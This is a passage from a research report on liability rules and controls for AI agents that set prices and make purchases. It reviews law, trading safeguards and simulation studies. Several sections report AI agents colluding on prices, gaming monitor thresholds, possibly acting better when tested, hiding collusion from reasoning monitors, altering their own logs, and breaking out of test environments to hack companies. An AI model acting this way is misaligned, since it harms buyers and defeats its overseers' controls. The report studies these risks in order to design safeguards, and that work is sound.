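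A negligence rule would make the owner pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The owner would have a reason to test the agent and read its emails, but little reason to do more than a court would expect. The rule's biggest weakness is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a general agent, and buyers would have to prove a lapse from records that the shop holds. Existing law also offers little to build on. A company does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by being careless, and ordinary negligence law often excludes purely financial losses. Moffatt recovered such a loss because the chatbot had given false information, but a shop that openly prices a lock at 35 has not misled its buyers.

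A duty to prevent foreseeable collusion would require an owner to act only when it had reason to expect collusion, for example if its agent could email the only other seller and the same model had formed cartels in published tests. The third condition in *VM Remonts* is close to such a duty, and Bristows reports that competition authorities increasingly ask whether an AI system's anti-competitive effects were foreseeable. The duty might discourage providers from publishing test results, because those results would make it easier to hold their customers liable.

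What an owner should have foreseen is also hard to determine. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour* that the third condition can never sensibly apply, because a company that knows nothing of its contractor's collusion could foresee it only by speculating. Experiments with AI agents give an owner more evidence than that, but their results are sometimes surprising. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two simulated firms use Google's Gemini to decide how much to produce of two products. Each firm took over one product within two rounds when prompted to be efficient, but they specialised only partly, and took five rounds to do so, when prompted to dominate the competition. Each test lasted just ten rounds, and firms can specialise for innocent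 reasons, so this is weak evidence of collusion. But if enough such results accumulate, an owner could foresee collusion by almost any agent, and the duty would in effect become strict liability.

The court in *VM Remonts* rejected a proposal that might suit AI agents better than contractors. Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the court, wanted to presume the client liable unless it could show that the contractor had acted outside its assigned tasks, that the client had taken precautions when hiring and supervising the contractor, and that the client had responded properly once it knew what the contractor had done. Sanchez-Graells welcomed the rejection. But the owner of an AI agent can store every prompt and email, while buyers have no access to them. A reversed burden of proof would reward owners for keeping those records. It would not help buyers if the agents had only watched each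 other's prices, unless a legislature first made that result unlawful.

### What product liability and AI law add

The EU's new product liability rules seem at first to fill part of the gap. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, who are liable for defects even if they were not at fault. According to its introductory text, a manufacturer should also remain liable for harm from a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour.

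Someone who overpaid for a lock still has no claim under the directive. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its introductory text, "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability, and an overcharge is a pure economic loss. The directive leaves other grounds for compensation intact, so buyers can still sue over a cartel if they can prove one.

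The EU has also dropped a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume in some circumstances that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. This would have made fault easier to prove, but charging a high price would still not have counted as a fault. The European Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would give up the plan because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments (Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025)). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)).

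The question has become urgent in the United States because models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found no clear answer in the law. The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, and members of Congress are drafting bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Lawsuits could work for people who bought the locks if the agents had emailed each other and someone found the emails, but probably not otherwise.

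## Which controls would work on general AI agents that buy and sell?

Limits on what an agent can spend, promise or charge would stop most runaway errors if software outside the agent enforces them. Steady high prices are much harder to prevent. The most promising controls change what sellers earn from high prices or how buyers find cheaper offers, and deployers have little reason to adopt either voluntarily.

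### What agents may already do

In November 2026 OpenAI gave its personal agents, called Dots, a payment tool. It hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment, for example with a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The tool was first available to American subscribers to the Pro plan. Dots themselves reached the $20-a-month plan in December (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026).

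Agents that work for shops can also propose prices. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* introduces a blueprint for a shopping agent and a merchant agent, and lists Shopify and Priceline among the companies that already offer Claude-based shopping agents. Anthropic's *Commerce agent* describes a design in which the shopping agent can fill a cart but can't place an order or move money. The merchant agent drafts price changes, promotions and restocking orders. Software checks each draft against the shop's limits when the agent proposes it and again before it takes effect. A person must then approve it outside the conversation. An approval typed into the chat has no effect, so a forged message can't change a price by itself.

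### Limits on prices and spending

A price floor stops an agent from selling below cost, and a ceiling would have stopped the loop that drove up the price of the fly book. Both work on any agent whose only way to change what customers pay is the price field. A general agent can also add a delivery fee to a capped price or use discount codes to get below a floor. The vending-machine agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, which didn't require changing the price of any item.

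An agent with a spending cap of $100 per purchase can still spend $20,000 in 200 purchases, so the deployer also needs a cap on the total. That total should include promises, such as store credit and special orders, as well as money already spent.

None of these controls prevents high prices that stay within the limits. In the market that Calvano and colleagues built, an agent allowed to raise its price by at most 5 per cent at a time could still get from the competitive price to the monopoly price in six steps.

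### What securities trading shows

Financial regulators have long experience with software that can spend large sums in seconds. The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to have the wrong price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, even when a client's software sends the orders.

Without such checks, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million from a software error. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new code to only seven of its eight servers. On 1 August 2012, the new system accidentally reactivated an old function on the eighth. This function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more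 than 4 million trades.

A limit on the size of each order would not have been enough, because the damage came from the number of orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that would block further orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to malfunction too. The market access rule was already in force, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it.

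EU rules that took effect in 2018 cover these failures in more detail. Trading firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their software sends. They must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Another rule, which fits the Knight case especially well, requires a strategy to switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on.

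These controls suit trading because every order passes through a broker or an exchange, where software can stop it. A payment tool such as OpenAI's could similarly block an agent's card purchases, and a marketplace could block the prices an agent sets. But an agent with an email account can agree to buy 500 bicycle locks without using either. The deployer would have to tell suppliers that the agent's orders are not valid without a separate confirmation.

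An emergency stop is also less complete in a shop than in trading, because it can't recall goods that have left the warehouse or withdraw a contract that a supplier has accepted. The stop should immediately cut off the agent's access to payments and listings. Knight's failure shows why operators shouldn't count on repairing the software while it is running.

Trading limits would not catch collusion. A price check that compares each order with recent market prices will accept a high price that all the sellers already charge. The simulated traders that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied kept their profits high by trading less, so caps on trading would not have affected them.

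### Approval by a person

Approval works best when the person who approves would bear the loss. A Dots user about to pay for the wrong item has good reason to refuse. A shopkeeper reviewing a price rise may welcome it, particularly since Anthropic's merchant agent shows a preview of the margin. The same approval step therefore protects the Dots user but not the shopkeeper's customers.

It also assumes there are few decisions to check. If a shop sells 500 products and reprices them every hour, someone would have to approve 12,000 prices a day. At three seconds each, that takes ten hours. Bristows recommend human oversight especially for price increases, which would reduce the work. But an agent can keep a price high by not cutting it, which leaves no increase to review.

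### Limits on what an agent can see

The RealPage settlement restricts the use of competitors' confidential data, but agents can also coordinate using public prices. Bichler and colleagues suggest that marketplaces give pricing agents delayed or averaged data instead of each rival's price history. In their experiments, giving agents summaries usually lowered prices, but just shortening the history did not.

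The effect depends on the rival. When an agent with summarised data could see the prices of a full-history agent, the market price averaged 98 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum. When the researchers hid those prices, the figure fell to about 62 per cent. The lower price is a real improvement for buyers but still far from competitive, and each figure comes from a single run.

Keeping rival prices from a general agent is much harder. If the deployer removes them from its data feed, the agent can open the competitor's website. Blocking the web would stop that, but the same agent may need the web to buy stock, and it might look in a competitor's shop. It can then use the prices it sees there when setting its own. A deployer could give buying and selling to separate agents with separate memories, but would lose much of the convenience of a general agent. Sellers can't hide their prices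 from everyone, because customers need to see them.

### Warnings and penalties

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three controls on the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The first control was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The second deducted damages from the agents' profits when prices stayed high, but the agents were not told how the deductions worked. The third added a seller that picked its prices at random from a narrow range around the original competitive price.

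The table shows the results for the last 50 rounds with the profit prompt. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Control | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning lowered prices, but most runs stayed above the competitive price. Damages brought the average close to the competitive price. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even after accounting for the drop it causes in the competitive price itself, from 1.47 to about 1.39. With the sales prompt, prices averaged slightly below the competitive level without any control. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and seven runs per condition.

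The damages formula has a weakness that doesn't show in the average. Each round, a seller pays a penalty of φ × X, where φ is the chance of detection and X is a running total of past overcharges that fades over time. If both sellers hold a steady price p above the competitive price of 1.47 and each sells q units a round, X settles at 1.5 × (p − 1.47) × q. φ settles at 0.02 if the price index z is below 0.2, and at 0.02 + 0.8 × (z − 0.2) otherwise.

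At the monopoly price, φ is 0.66 and the penalty is about 16. That cuts each seller's profit from 34 to 17, less than the 22 it would earn by competing. But at a price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, φ is only 0.26 and the penalty is about 4, which leaves a profit of roughly 27. Moderate collusion would therefore still have earned more than competing. Garra's agents mostly failed to find it, but a more capable agent might. A stricter formula could remove this incentive, but any version needs an estimate of the competitive price, which authorities rarely have.

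Fines worked less well in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026). The sellers ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and a second copy of that model decided how much to fine them. The sellers' average profit gain fell only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.39.

### Enforced market rules against a written ban

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with rules enforced by software. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product and facing little competition in it. The researchers tested six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with 90 runs for each set of rules.

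In the enforced version, a program without a language model monitored market shares and production for signs that firms were dividing the market. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits to reduce their fines.

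| Rules | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced market division in all six pairings, although the agents did not always comply. The enforcement program issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

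This is the strongest evidence that enforcement works better than instructions, but it doesn't show that buyers paid less. The study measured how the firms divided production, and the program's alarms used the same measures. An agent could learn to keep its market share below the alarm level and still restrict output. The researchers acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. They also tuned the penalties in this market before the final runs, so the rules might work less well in other markets.

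### Instructions and training

An instruction to avoid collusion can raise prices with one model and lower them with another. When Riemer and colleagues gave their small model this instruction, its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 and its profit gain fell to 0.19. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, a similar instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's prices almost to cost. Riemer and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better than their small model did. A deployer therefore has to test the instruction on the model it uses, and test it again after every update.

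General agents are also harder to control because a ban on collusion is only one of many lines of text they read. The user may later add instructions that conflict with the ban, and the agent may reinterpret it, like the vending-machine agent that considered passing off price-fixing as "market stabilization".

Changing the model itself may work better than instructing it. Riemer and colleagues compared their model's internal activity at moments when its behaviour had moved most towards collusion with its activity at moments when it had moved most towards competition. They then shifted that activity in the competitive direction as the model wrote. Prices fell to 1.49 and the profit gain to 0.01, almost exactly the competitive level. The method also worked with three sellers and with other models that were not too small.

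A nudge in the opposite direction raised the profit gain to 0.78. Other language models that read the agents' reasoning could not tell the difference, and one put the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. So a provider could build in a preference for competition, but someone with access to the model could also build in collusion that would not show in its written reasoning. Most deployers of closed models cannot do either. The experiment covered only pricing, so it does not show how the change would affect an agent's purchases or negotiations.

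### Testing and certification

Riemer and colleagues argue that AI agents that reason in text should need a certificate before they make market decisions. They want firms to prove that their agents compete, because neither the prompt nor the agent's reasoning reliably shows whether it will collude. Their proposal has four main principles:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train models to pass them.
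- Examiners judge the agent by its prices and profits, and require prices near the competitive level, not just low profit.
- The agent faces many kinds of rivals, including copies of itself and agents known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template and lapses if anyone changes the instructions or the model.

One objection is that a company's managers may lawfully follow a rival's prices, so machines would have to meet a stricter standard than people. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents make it easier. Their reply is persuasive for markets with two or three similar agents, but less so as a presumption about every reasoning agent, since many of those tested compete when their rivals, instructions or data are different.

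Thorough testing would also be a lot of work. Bichler and colleagues propose varying whether the agent sees rivals' prices, how the software presents past results, whether the agent names one price or several, how often it acts and how much it remembers. Two settings for each would give 32 versions. Testing every version against six kinds of rivals, with 20 runs of 300 rounds each, would involve more than a million pricing decisions for one product. An agent might still recognise the test and behave better than usual. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, because its written reasoning may not show it.

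The fourth principle is the hardest to apply to a general agent. The agent's user can give it new instructions every day, so the certificate would lapse almost immediately. Certification makes more sense for a narrow product, such as a merchant agent with fixed instructions and limits. Rules could then require a general agent to leave pricing decisions to a certified tool whose prices it cannot change.

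### Keeping records

Audits and lawsuits depend on records, although records don't prevent collusion or errors. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the prompt, the data and notes the agent saw, the price it recommended, how the software chose the final price, and any human override. Bristows also recommends logging approvals and changes to the model. A regret audit would need the seller's costs as well.

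An agent with access to its own files could alter or delete its log, so separate software has to write it. The log in the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues only accepted new entries. It linked each penalty to the evidence behind it and to a digital fingerprint of the rules in force. If anyone had changed the rules afterwards, the fingerprint would no longer have matched them.

For a general agent, the log must also cover emails, web pages and deals with other agents, much of which is private or belongs to someone else. Someone also has to read the important parts of the log. Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before the market opened on the day of the loss. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

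### Marketplace design

A marketplace can reward sellers for cutting prices, which weakens collusion without anyone having to prove it. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that show cheaper sellers to more customers. In simulations with Q-learning, a simple rule of this kind was not always enough, because the algorithms could take turns at being the cheapest. Rules that also gave a lasting advantage to a seller that had cut its price led to low prices.

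Letting a seller who undercuts keep the best position in the marketplace removes the usual reason not to undercut. Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a round by colluding, and either could earn 100 once by undercutting. If the undercutter then earns 60 a round because it keeps the best position, undercutting is more profitable no matter how much the seller values future profits.

This control is attractive for general agents because it doesn't depend on how the seller's agent works. But the marketplace has to apply it, and the marketplace may earn more commission when prices are high. Sellers could also lower the listed price and raise the delivery fee, so the ranking has to use the total price. It is also unclear what happens when the customers are agents too. They might compare every offer, which would make the ranking unnecessary. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso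 in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at the buyers' expense.

Attracting more sellers is a less reliable solution than Garra's experiment suggests. The extra seller in that experiment priced near the competitive level and never learned to price differently. When Bichler and colleagues put four full-history agents in one market, all four charged the maximum from round 74 onwards. That was a single run, but it suggests that a new seller helps most if its agent doesn't join the others in charging high prices.

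### How the controls compare

| Control | Failure addressed | Evidence | Fit for general agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits | Absurd prices | Real pricing errors | Good, if they cover fees and discounts |
| Spending caps and halts | Runaway purchases | Knight Capital and trading rules | Good, if they also cover contracts |
| Human approval | Unwanted purchases, manipulation | Little direct testing | Good for purchases, weak for frequent repricing |
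| Limits on rival data | Coordinated high prices | Simulations with mixed results | Weak if the agent can search the web |
| Instructions | Collusion | Simulations; effects vary by model | Unreliable alone |
| Changes to the model | Collusion | Pricing simulations with small models | Untested beyond pricing |
| Automatic penalties | High prices, market division | Simulations; one with 90 runs per condition | Possible where an authority can measure competition |
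| Certification | Collusion before release | A proposal, not yet tried | Better for narrow pricing tools |
| Records | Undetected or unprovable misconduct | Knight's unread warnings | Good, if separate software keeps them and someone reads them |
| Marketplace ranking | Steady high prices | Theory and Q-learning simulations | Promising, but untested with language-model agents |
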